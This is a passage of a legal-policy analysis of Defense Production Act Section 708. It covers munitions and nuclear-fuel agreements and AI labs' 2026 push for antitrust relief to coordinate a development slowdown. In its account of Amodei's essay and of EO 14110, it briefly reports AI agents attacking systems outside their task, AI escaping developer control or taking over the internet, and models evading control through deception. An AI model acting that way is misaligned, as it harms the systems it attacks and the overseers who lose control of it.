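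His remark made the plan sound further along than it was. The memorandum had only allowed the Pentagon to begin the Section 708 process. A supplier that relied on his remark and discussed production with a competitor that afternoon would have had no antitrust defense.

Cadenazzi wanted to bring all the makers of solid rocket motors into one room. He said the military had long worried about having too few suppliers, but that 10 to 12 companies now wanted to make these motors. He wanted to know how best to approach that market. Companies might also discuss workers, engineering, materials, electronics and how the military certifies their products.

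Certification is one subject companies may need to discuss with each other. If three missile makers each run their own tests on the same igniter, its manufacturer may have to qualify it three times. The missile makers could agree on one test without discussing prices, and the igniter could enter production sooner.

Sharing investment plans is more sensitive because it could weaken competition even under an agreement intended to increase output. If twelve companies reveal where they intend to build rocket motor factories, some may decide the market is too crowded and drop out. The remaining factories might get skilled workers and scarce materials more quickly, but the Pentagon would have fewer companies to choose from when it next bought motors.

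### No munitions agreement by December 2026

As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a draft munitions agreement, and the Justice Department does not appear to have approved one. By December 5, 177 days had passed since the memorandum, about as long as the 178 days the Energy Department took to publish its nuclear draft after the President's order.

In an August memo, the Pentagon also gave companies 21 days to submit plans for "significantly faster" weapons production, according to *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans* (Oliverio, 2026). *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on September 21 that the deadline had passed without the Pentagon making the plans public.

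A company doesn't need Section 708 to answer such a request, because telling a customer how fast it can produce is not an agreement with a competitor. The Pentagon can also compare the plans itself. If several companies rely on the same igniter factory, officials may spot the problem without bringing the companies together.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted in June that it was unclear what voluntary agreements would add to the administration's existing talks with contractors. That uncertainty could make the Attorney General's finding harder to justify. The Pentagon would have the best case for agreements on subjects such as common testing, which companies cannot settle by sending separate reports.

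### How the two uses compare

| | Nuclear fuel | Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-threat finding | The Energy Department inferred it from the President's order | The President made it expressly |
| Reasons | Foreign dependence, a weak fuel industry, and demand for power, including for AI | Limited capacity, fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks |
| Purpose | To secure fuel at every stage, with related work on jobs and finance | To increase the supply of munitions, missiles and equipment |
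| Main customers | Power companies, with some military demand | The military |
| Status in early December 2026 | Agreement and three plans approved | No draft or approval announced |

Using Section 708 is easier to justify for munitions than for nuclear fuel, because a missile shortage directly affects the military, whereas most nuclear fuel produces electricity for civilians. The Energy Department answered this objection in its FAQ by saying that "energy security is national security" and citing the President's declaration of an energy emergency. It could also cite the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense, which includes energy production.

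If that definition lapsed with most of the Act on December 11, the nuclear agreement should survive, but officials would find the civilian part of its purpose harder to defend. They could still cite naval reactors and nuclear weapons. A munitions agreement would hardly need the definition.

The nuclear agreement is also much broader. It extends from uranium mines to spent fuel and includes workforce and finance, which affect nearly every nuclear company. The Pentagon could start with a single product, such as rocket motors, which would make it easier to show why the companies that make it needed to cooperate and which topics they should avoid.

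Both projects aim to increase output, which helps officials justify them under antitrust law. If the projects succeed, power companies will have more fuel to buy and the military will have more missiles, so the main customers have little reason to sue. The companies most likely to object are those left out, such as a reactor developer that missed a joint fuel order or a new rocket motor maker that lost its financing after its rivals compared plans.

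## The AI companies' request for antitrust relief in 2026

The President started the nuclear and munitions projects, whereas in AI the push to cooperate came from employees and chief executives who wanted to slow development. By the end of September 2026, their companies faced a lawsuit and had a voluntary accord with the White House, but they had no agreement under Section 708.

### The employees' petition

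On July 29, 2026, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported that employees of those four AI developers had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to help build a plan for slowing AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

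The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a standard problem in game theory. Each lab might prefer that they all slow down, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others. Antitrust law makes this worse by discouraging the labs from agreeing to slow down together.

### The exemption in the defense bill

Members of Congress had begun drafting an exemption before the petition appeared. On June 18, Representative Latta of Ohio proposed adding one to the House version of the annual defense policy bill (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators Adam Schiff of California and Jim Banks of Indiana submitted a nearly identical amendment to the Senate version on July 13, according to the Congressional Record.

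Both texts would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or help one another, in good faith, to deal with certain AI security risks, such as AI that helps to build a biological weapon, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes its developer's control. They could also coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI if they first sent the government written notice describing the risk and the proposed limit.

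That second part describes a coordinated pause, so the exemption was narrow in the purposes it allowed but not in what companies could do to pursue them.

Like Section 708, the exemption would work as a defense that companies have to prove. It would ask much less of the government:

| | Latta's proposed exemption | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the cooperation | The companies | The President or a delegate |
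| Government approval | None, but officials must receive notice before a coordinated delay | The sponsoring agency and the Attorney General must both approve |
| Public record | The notice stays secret | The finding is public, and generally the agreement too |
| Supervision | None required | Active supervision |
| Company's motive | The company must prove good faith and an exclusive security purpose | The company's opponent must prove a purpose of violating the antitrust laws |
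| Expiry date | None | Five years, renewable |

Companies could begin a pause as soon as they sent their notice, which would be a great advantage after an alarming test result. But no official would have decided beforehand whether the companies needed an agreement, and their customers might not know they had made one.

Both texts protect companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but neither expressly protects the delay itself. The notice requirement suggests that the drafters meant to cover it. A plaintiff could still argue that the protection covers only the companies' discussions.

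Another weakness of Latta's version for the companies is that they would have no exemption if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A company could send its notice, keep to its terms and still lose the defense because an agency disagreed about what was reasonable.

Neither text appears to have become law. The Senate ordered the Schiff-Banks amendment to "lie on the table", the usual treatment of an amendment that has been filed but not taken up. The House Rules Committee chose a structured rule for the defense bill, so only amendments it selected could reach the floor. Gold wrote on September 17 that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Her past tense, and the weaker "sought" in a headline, suggest that the exemption was dropped during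 later negotiations.

A separate bill in Congress addresses how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. It was introduced on July 23 and went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026).

### Amodei's essay and Altman's reply

On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with other labs on voluntary safety standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026). He wanted to start with how labs monitor their models for misbehavior, which would be fairly safe under antitrust law. But he also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, which come much closer to a limit on output.

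Anthropic's chief executive went further that weekend, on September 12 or 13, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so it could advance faster than developers' ability to control it. Second, in a recent incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

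He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the second step raises a serious antitrust problem. A company that lets in evaluators on its own has made no agreement with its competitors, and the Sherman Act doesn't apply to negotiations between governments. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said government mediation would help and certain safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver.

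"Waiver" is an imprecise word for what the companies needed, because no official can waive the claims of states or private plaintiffs. The companies would need either a new act of Congress or an agreement approved under Section 708.

Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training. But he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plaintiff's lawyer would cite that phrase, because if all the labs slow down together, their customers cannot switch to a faster rival.

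Two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, also responded favorably to Amodei's proposal.

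Altman's decision was not necessarily reckless. If the labs were comparing ways to monitor their models, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and they would have a good case. If they were discussing when each would release its next model, they would have needed the waiver.

### Suspicion from the FTC chair

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on September 15 at an event at Georgetown University, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and many regulations at the same time. In his view, the regulations would be barriers to entry that protect established companies from challengers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described his remarks as the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed Amodei's request. Ferguson did not name Anthropic. He said that he was giving a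 personal opinion and that President Trump would set federal AI policy.

Lehane had tried to answer the objection about barriers a week earlier. He wanted federal safety requirements to apply only to the handful of well-resourced labs that build the most capable models. Small companies could still enter the market without meeting the requirements, but a successful startup would become subject to them just as it became a serious competitor.

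Ferguson's opinion would also matter if the government tried to use Section 708. The Attorney General would have to consult him about an agreement among AI developers, and its sponsor would have to expect his opposition, though he could not veto the agreement.

In August, the month before the essay appeared, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks was objecting to regulation, though, and someone who dislikes licensing could still want companies to be free to cooperate.

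### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a class on September 18 in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages and an injunction. The people allegedly harmed include paid subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

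As Stan explains, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements. They have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer to make an agreement and the response to it as acceptance. They also use the request for a waiver against the companies, arguing that Amodei's remark shows the companies understood the legal risk and that Altman's decision to go ahead anyway shows intent.

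The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They don't need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a company can't defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition is dangerous.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) may also help them. A Texas cinema operator had sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose minimum ticket prices and other limits on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to prove a conspiracy, even without evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another. Each knew that the others had received the proposal and that the plan depended on their cooperation. An essay addressed to a whole industry could serve the same function as that letter.

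The companies' best answer is probably that they made no agreement. An executive who praises the idea of slowing down has not committed the company to do it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that pausing raises little antitrust concern when each lab decides for itself under public pressure. Lehane's statement weakens this answer because it shows that three of the companies were in contact, and the case may depend on what they discussed.

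The companies can also argue that they were only asking for a change in the law. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by lobbying together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. This rule should protect the request for a waiver, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down in the meantime. A judge may also admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct, as the Court noted in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965).

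Damages would be difficult to prove. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and claims that, without the agreement, the product would have been worth $22. To support the $2 claim, the plaintiffs need evidence about a better model that does not exist or was never released. Amodei predicted that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown. If he is right, the loss would be even harder to measure. For the injunction, the plaintiffs only have to show a threat of harm.

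As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether the case can go forward.

Section 708 would give the companies in this suit little protection, even if the government began work on an agreement now. The defense covers only conduct under an agreement that the President or a delegate initiated, and the weeks of work that Lehane described came before any such step. An approved agreement could help the companies resist an injunction by protecting their future conduct, but they could still owe damages for their earlier work.

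### The White House accord of September 29

Eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed the Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

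An accord that competitors sign at the White House might look like a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. It does not meet the Act's requirements:

| What Section 708 requires | What happened with the accord |
|---|---|
| A finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense | No finding appears to be public, but the President need not publish one |
| Published rules for making agreements | FEMA's general rules existed, but no agency appears to have applied them |
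| Development meetings with public notice, antitrust officials and a transcript | The companies met the President, with no sign of these safeguards |
| A sponsor's written certification that the agreement is necessary | None appears to exist |
| The Attorney General's written finding, published in the Federal Register | None appears to exist |
| Active government supervision | The companies oversee themselves, with audits |

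Some of these gaps matter less than others. The President took part personally, so the ten-day consultation that binds his delegates did not apply. He may also have made a direct-threat finding without announcing it. But the Attorney General cannot approve an agreement in secret, because it takes effect only after the Attorney General's finding appears in the Federal Register. Without that publication, the signatories have no Section 708 defense for carrying out the accord.

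An unnoticed approval is also unlikely because there was little time for one. The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, whereas FEMA needed 143 days to get its agreement approved during a pandemic and the Energy Department needed 210.

The signatories may not need much antitrust protection for the accord itself, since each company can improve its internal controls or hire an auditor without limiting what it sells. Two of them would face greater risk if they agreed to delay a model and cited the accord as their authority. Its reported terms don't cover such a delay, and under *Socony-Vacuum*, informal encouragement from officials offers little defense. The medical distributors had a somewhat better argument in 2020 because the Justice Department reasoned that FEMA was compelling and supervising much of their work, whereas an accord without binding rules does not compel the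 companies to do anything.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If that is a fair summary, Trump was not trying to authorize a slowdown. A Section 708 agreement would put officials in charge of the companies' meetings, whereas the accord left the companies to run their own safety programs.

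### Section 708 as an alternative

Section 708 has played only a small part in the debate over AI. Some supporters of a slowdown have suggested using it because an agreement among leading developers to limit supply could come close to a criminal violation, and the President can authorize cooperation under the Act. They think such an agreement might be legal even without the Act, since courts judge many professional standards under the rule of reason. The 2026 bills instead proposed a new exemption.

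Yet Section 708 would meet part of Amodei's request. He asked for government mediation as well as legal protection, and under Section 708 an official would call and chair the meetings. The process would also address some of the distrust, because antitrust enforcers would attend the meetings and the public could usually read the agreement.

However, the companies cannot start the process themselves. Latta's exemption would let them act without first persuading any official, which may explain why it appeals to them.

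### Do the companies need relief?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse". They did not oppose safety talks, and proposed a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public.

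A company in the lead has something to gain if everyone slows down, but a pause among the leaders alone would give other developers time to catch up. The leaders would keep their positions only if the pause, or a regulation that accompanied it, also held back the companies behind them. Ferguson's objection to combining regulation with an exemption is therefore stronger than an objection to either one alone. An agreement that left smaller developers free to compete would be easier to defend against that objection, but it would do less to slow AI.

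Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the benefit is clear. An article in Just Security makes a similar case. Business reviews and FTC advisory opinions often take months, and AI research moves too fast to wait for them. Researchers often work together without the formal contracts that would let them use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

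The Justice Department can work faster than that. In 2020, it answered the medical distributors in five days. But the government was asking those companies to cooperate in an emergency, and AI developers can't count on the same urgency from officials who distrust their motives.

It is harder to say how much useful safety work the law has prevented. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperate to some extent through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI went ahead without a waiver in September. But the *Buist* plaintiffs sued within days of Altman's announcement, which a lawyer advising a smaller lab would probably take as a reason for caution. An article in Lawfare points out that cooperation involving unreleased models or unpublished safety research may face more legal uncertainty. Labs might want both outside experts and other labs to examine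 such models and research.

The case for antitrust relief is much stronger for sharing safety methods than for a pause in development. Labs that share a method for detecting a dangerous model are not withholding anything from their customers. Congress could protect that sharing without protecting agreements on the pace of development, but the 2026 amendments put both into the same exemption. As a result, anyone who distrusted agreements on pace had a reason to oppose the amendments as a whole.

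By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei said that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and unilaterally. Neither the law nor the unilateral steps would involve an agreement with rivals, so neither would require antitrust relief. But Congress would have to pass the law, and until it did, Anthropic's rivals would be free to move ahead.

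Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". If Anthropic seeks an agreement with its competitors, it will therefore probably ask for limits on the rate of progress, which are harder to define and check than a complete halt.

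## Whether "national defense" can cover AI safety

Section 708 could cover an agreement to limit the pace of AI development only if the agreement would "help provide for the national defense". No court has decided whether an AI safety agreement would meet that test. Even if the government approved one, the companies would lose their antitrust defense and might owe treble damages if a judge later found that the statute didn't cover it.

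### How the definition grew

The Act defines "national defense" in 50 U.S.C. 4552. In 1950, the term meant the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Congress has since rewritten the definition and extended it several times. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code record the first three of these additions:

| Year | What Congress added |
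|---|---|
| 1970 | Space |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law |
| 2003 | Protecting and restoring critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and help for other countries' critical infrastructure |

The Act's current definition of "national defense", which FindLaw reproduces, covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure.

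Supporters of an AI agreement can point out that Congress has repeatedly extended the definition of "national defense" to civilian dangers. Opponents can reply that Congress amended the definition each time and has never added AI. But the definition mostly lists things to protect rather than causes of harm. If an AI system shut down the power grid, repairing the grid would be infrastructure restoration, just as it would be after a storm.

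In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects to the "ever-expanding definition" of national defense and argues that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries. In October 2026, the Trump administration planned to use the Act's funding to increase fuel refining and lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Preventing an attack on the power grid is closer to the ordinary idea of defense than lowering gasoline prices is, but the gasoline program has the advantage that the definition explicitly mentions energy production.

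### Which AI risks fit

| Part of the definition | AI risk that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Military production | Unreliable or compromised models in military equipment | Limits on development could also slow military AI |
| Energy production | Attacks that stop power plants or fuel pipelines | Covers only the energy supply |
| Homeland security | Terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon | The Act's own examples all concern terrorism |
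| Critical infrastructure protection | Cyberattacks on power, water, banking or communications | The agreement has to protect the infrastructure, not just slow AI |
| Emergency preparedness | Accidents, including loss of control | The activity must be carried out under the Stafford Act |
| Directly related activity | Shared testing for one of these dangers | The connection must be direct |

Cyberattacks are the AI risk that most easily fits under "national defense." The Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, which includes economic security and public health. The definition applies regardless of who or what attacks those systems. It would therefore cover Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, if the government accepted that such an attack was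 possible.

The terms of the agreement matter as much as the danger it addresses. Suppose several developers agree to withhold a model that can break into power-plant control systems until the plants' owners have fixed the flaws it exploits. That delay directly protects the plants. If the developers instead agree to train all their models more slowly for a year, the sponsor has to show how slower progress in areas such as translation and medical research helps protect the plants.

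Biological weapons fit best under homeland security, which the Act describes as including efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, reduce vulnerability to them, limit their damage and recover from them. The Act's declaration of policy calls for using its powers to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorists. An agreement to stop models from teaching terrorists how to make a pathogen would directly serve that policy.

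Laboratory accidents involving AI fit less easily under homeland security. The Defense Production Act's definition of that term uses the word "includes", which suggests that its list is not complete, but every item listed concerns terrorism, and judges often read a general term in light of its examples. Emergency preparedness would be a better basis, because the Stafford Act covers disasters caused by "an accidental or man-caused event".

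The same words could cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. But the Defense Production Act covers only emergency preparedness "conducted pursuant to" the relevant part of the Stafford Act. FEMA runs most of that work, so the government would probably have to make the agreement part of a FEMA program. A sponsor could also rely on infrastructure protection by identifying the systems that an uncontrolled AI might damage.

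Some concerns about AI would not fit the definition. Lost jobs, copyright infringement and a gradual loss of human influence over the economy may be serious problems, but a sponsor would struggle to connect them to a defense program. An agreement that listed them among its main purposes would be easy for a plaintiff to challenge.

The phrase "any directly related activity" may not cover activities related only to critical infrastructure protection. It appears in the definition's first sentence, with military production and homeland security, while critical infrastructure protection is in the second, so a plaintiff could argue that the phrase covers only activities related to the items in the first. A sponsor relying on infrastructure would therefore do better to argue that testing dangerous models is itself a way to protect infrastructure.

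The definition also describes national defense largely in terms of "programs", so a careful sponsor would identify the government program that the agreement supports, such as a federal effort to secure the power grid. Otherwise, the companies might appear to be protecting the public only in a general way, which the definition does not cover.

### A threat that has not happened yet

The direct-threat finding must be about conditions that exist now. Under the U.S. Code's wording, however, they need only be conditions that "may pose" a threat, so the harm can be in the future.

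For AI, the existing conditions could be that current models help users attack computer systems and that developers can't reliably control these models. Officials would have a weaker case if they could only predict that some later model would be dangerous, but they could still cite the current race to build that model as an existing condition.

A stricter reading has some historical support. A White House file on the 1975 bill, now in the Ford Library, described the required finding as one of a "direct threat to the national defense", without the words "may pose".

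But Congress enacted the words missing from the file. It had also dropped Senator Proxmire's proposal to require "an imminent or probable danger". Suppose experts put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on the power grid in the next five years at 5 percent. That attack is neither imminent nor probable, but current conditions "may" still pose a threat. Officials have applied the same low threshold to peacetime sealift agreements.

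The requirement that the threat be "direct" is harder to meet. If a model could help someone disable a water plant, the threat is fairly direct, even though a person has to choose to misuse the model. The threat would be too remote if it depended on AI reducing employment, then tax revenue, and eventually military spending. Loss of control is harder to classify. Its effects on infrastructure could be immediate, but experts disagree about how likely it is, which affects whether conditions "may" pose a threat, not whether the threat is direct.

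A sponsor could also cite a threat to preparedness programs. If AI finds software flaws faster than the government's cybersecurity staff can fix them, it may threaten an existing program before any attack succeeds. This argument depends less on speculation about future models, and it would support a temporary limit better than a permanent one.

### How closely a court would review the finding

A plaintiff could challenge the finding directly or in an antitrust suit against the companies. Either way, the outcome would depend heavily on who made the finding.

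Courts give the President broad discretion. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal decisions. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that courts can't review how the President uses discretion that a statute gives him. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld limits on entry to the United States imposed under a law that requires a presidential finding, and doubted that judges could demand a more detailed explanation than the President had given.

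A judge would probably accept a President's finding that current AI models may threaten critical infrastructure. The judge would be less likely to accept a finding that AI companies were earning too little, because that is not what Congress asked the President to determine.

A delegate would have less protection. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from much of the Administrative Procedure Act (sections 551 through 559 of Title 5), but the exemption does not cover the later sections on judicial review. An opponent could argue that a Commerce Secretary's finding was arbitrary or that the stated reason was false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the explanation contrived. If emails showed that an official had invented a security threat to protect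 the leading AI developers from competition, a court could reject the official's finding too.

AI companies would thus be safer with a finding the President had signed, like the one for munitions, than with one from a department.

They would get less help from the government's reading of the law itself. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still respect an agency's judgment where Congress has given it discretion.

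A court reviewing an AI agreement would decide independently whether "homeland security" can include an AI accident, but would largely defer to the President on whether today's models may cause one. A detailed technical report would help with that factual judgment but would not broaden the definition of "homeland security."

Under *Loper Bright*, judges may give some weight to an interpretation that officials adopted early and applied consistently. The sealift agreements show decades of such practice in interpreting the words "may pose". Officials have no comparable record of applying Section 708 to AI.

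### Whether an agreement must increase production

The Defense Production Act exists mainly to increase production, but a coordinated pause would hold products back. Whether Section 708 allows an agreement to pause depends partly on which version of its purpose clause applies.

Until Congress broadened the clause in 2009, agreements had to work through "the development of preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply" beyond essential civilian needs. FEMA's rules still contain that older requirement. If the Commerce Department adopted those rules for AI without updating them, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had to meet it.

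The plaintiff would first argue that, because "and" ordinarily means both, an agreement must develop a preparedness program and also expand production. A coordinated pause might do the first but would almost certainly not expand production.

The companies would answer that the two aims describe what voluntary agreements do as a group. A college that exists for "the study of law and the practice of music" doesn't require every student to do both. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a criminal sentencing case, the Supreme Court also explained that "and" can join items that apply separately, depending on the context.

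The companies have the better argument that "and" doesn't require an agreement to both prepare for emergencies and expand productive capacity. An agreement among power companies to share repair crews after an attack would prepare for an emergency without adding productive capacity, and it would be strange for a law about preparedness to exclude it. An AI agreement would still have to qualify as a preparedness program. A delay that gave hospitals time to secure their computers might qualify, but a delay without any protective work probably wouldn't.

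The companies could also argue that a pause meets the production aim because it would eventually increase the supply of safe AI. That is possible if, for example, the delay lets them fix a flaw that makes a model useless to the military. But many cartels could claim that selling less now would help them sell something better later, so a judge would want specific evidence.

These arguments matter much less under the current clause. Courts generally assume that Congress means to change the law when it deletes a requirement, and the remaining words don't distinguish between increasing output and limiting it.

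Opponents of a pause can still argue that the Act is meant to support production, not halt it. The official heading of Section 708 mentions "expansion of production capacity and supply". The FTC describes the agreements as solving "production and distribution problems" that weaken defense preparedness. The Act's declaration of policy is largely about whether American industry can supply what the country needs, and it directs officials to consider how their plans will affect competition.

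A court can use a heading to interpret unclear text, but not to override clear text. Supporters can also cite the Act's declaration of policy, which calls for preparedness programs to respond to domestic emergencies. The declaration also accepts that the government may sometimes have to divert materials and facilities from ordinary use, which can leave civilians with less.

The history of Section 708 also supports reading it to allow agreements that restrict activity. Lenders used it to withhold loans under the Voluntary Credit Restraint Program of 1951. Congress banned such credit agreements in 1952 and lifted the ban in 1969, and it would have had no reason to do either if Section 708 had never allowed companies to hold something back. However, the lenders refused some loans so that more money would go to defense production. AI developers who left their computers idle would not be redirecting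 resources to defense in this way, but they might be if they used the computers to test models for military customers or to find flaws in vital software.

The better reading is that Section 708 now permits an agreement to limit output if the limit protects something covered by the definition of national defense. A sponsor would have trouble using that reading to justify a general slowdown in AI development. Officials must also certify that the agreement is necessary, and they would have to explain why the military would be better off with slower progress in a technology it uses. An exception for military work would partly answer that objection, but it would leave some of the most dangerous uses of AI outside the agreement.

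### The reporting rule of 2023

The government has used the Act to address AI safety once, though not under Section 708. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The initial reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

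The order addressed models that could make biological or other weapons much easier to build, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A Section 708 agreement might address similar dangers, so the order shows that a President and his lawyers thought the Act could cover them.

It did not establish that they were right. The order relied on the Act's power to collect information, which is now Section 705. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that section lets the President demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Section 708 contains no equally broad language about what competitors may agree to do. Requiring a company to report a test result is also a much smaller step than letting it agree with its rivals to delay a product.

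Critics, including Republican politicians and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity Foundation, objected that Congress wrote the Act to help industry produce goods in an emergency, not to supervise a new technology. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. The administration described the reports as a way to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, which made them sound more like a supply program. The department also argued that military suppliers were coming to depend on AI models.

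That argument is reasonable for a model used in a weapon or a military cybersecurity system, but less convincing for a chatbot that the armed forces don't use. The courts never settled the dispute, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the proposed rule became final. Judges applying *Loper Bright* would probably give this interpretation little weight, since one administration adopted it and the next abandoned the order.

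### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for almost the opposite purpose. Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might invoke the Act to force the company to allow all lawful uses. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

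The Pentagon went ahead with the label and did not issue an order under the Act, so no court decided whether such an order would have been legal. Title I lets the government put its own orders first, for services as well as materials. According to FindLaw, the Act defines materials to include products and the technical information or services that go with them. A Claude subscription would probably qualify. It is less clear that the Pentagon could have made Anthropic build a different version of Claude or accept terms it did not offer other customers.

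The dispute helps AI companies on one point, because the government can hardly deny that frontier models matter to national defense after threatening to seize priority over one. But the government wanted to remove a developer's limits, and a coordinated pause would add more. Any official who sponsored a pause would have to explain why restrictions that the Pentagon had called harmful in February were now necessary.

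Anthropic's limits applied to the military's own use, while an agreement could restrict only public releases and let the military keep its access. The other developers might not accept that arrangement, since some of their employees might object to supplying the military with a model too dangerous to sell to anyone else.

### The major questions doctrine

Opponents of an AI agreement would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic and political importance in vague or little-used statutory language. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that would have moved electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to make that choice.

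A slowdown of frontier AI could affect investment, employment and military power across the country. Congress wrote Section 708 with factories and shipping in mind, and no sponsor has used it for anything like a slowdown. In 2026, members of Congress also proposed an antitrust exemption for AI coordination. A plaintiff would argue that the exemption would be unnecessary if Section 708 already gave the President this power.

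That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because Latta's exemption would have let companies start work without official approval, which would have been useful even if Section 708 already covered AI. The plaintiff would do better to emphasize how large and unusual the agreement was.

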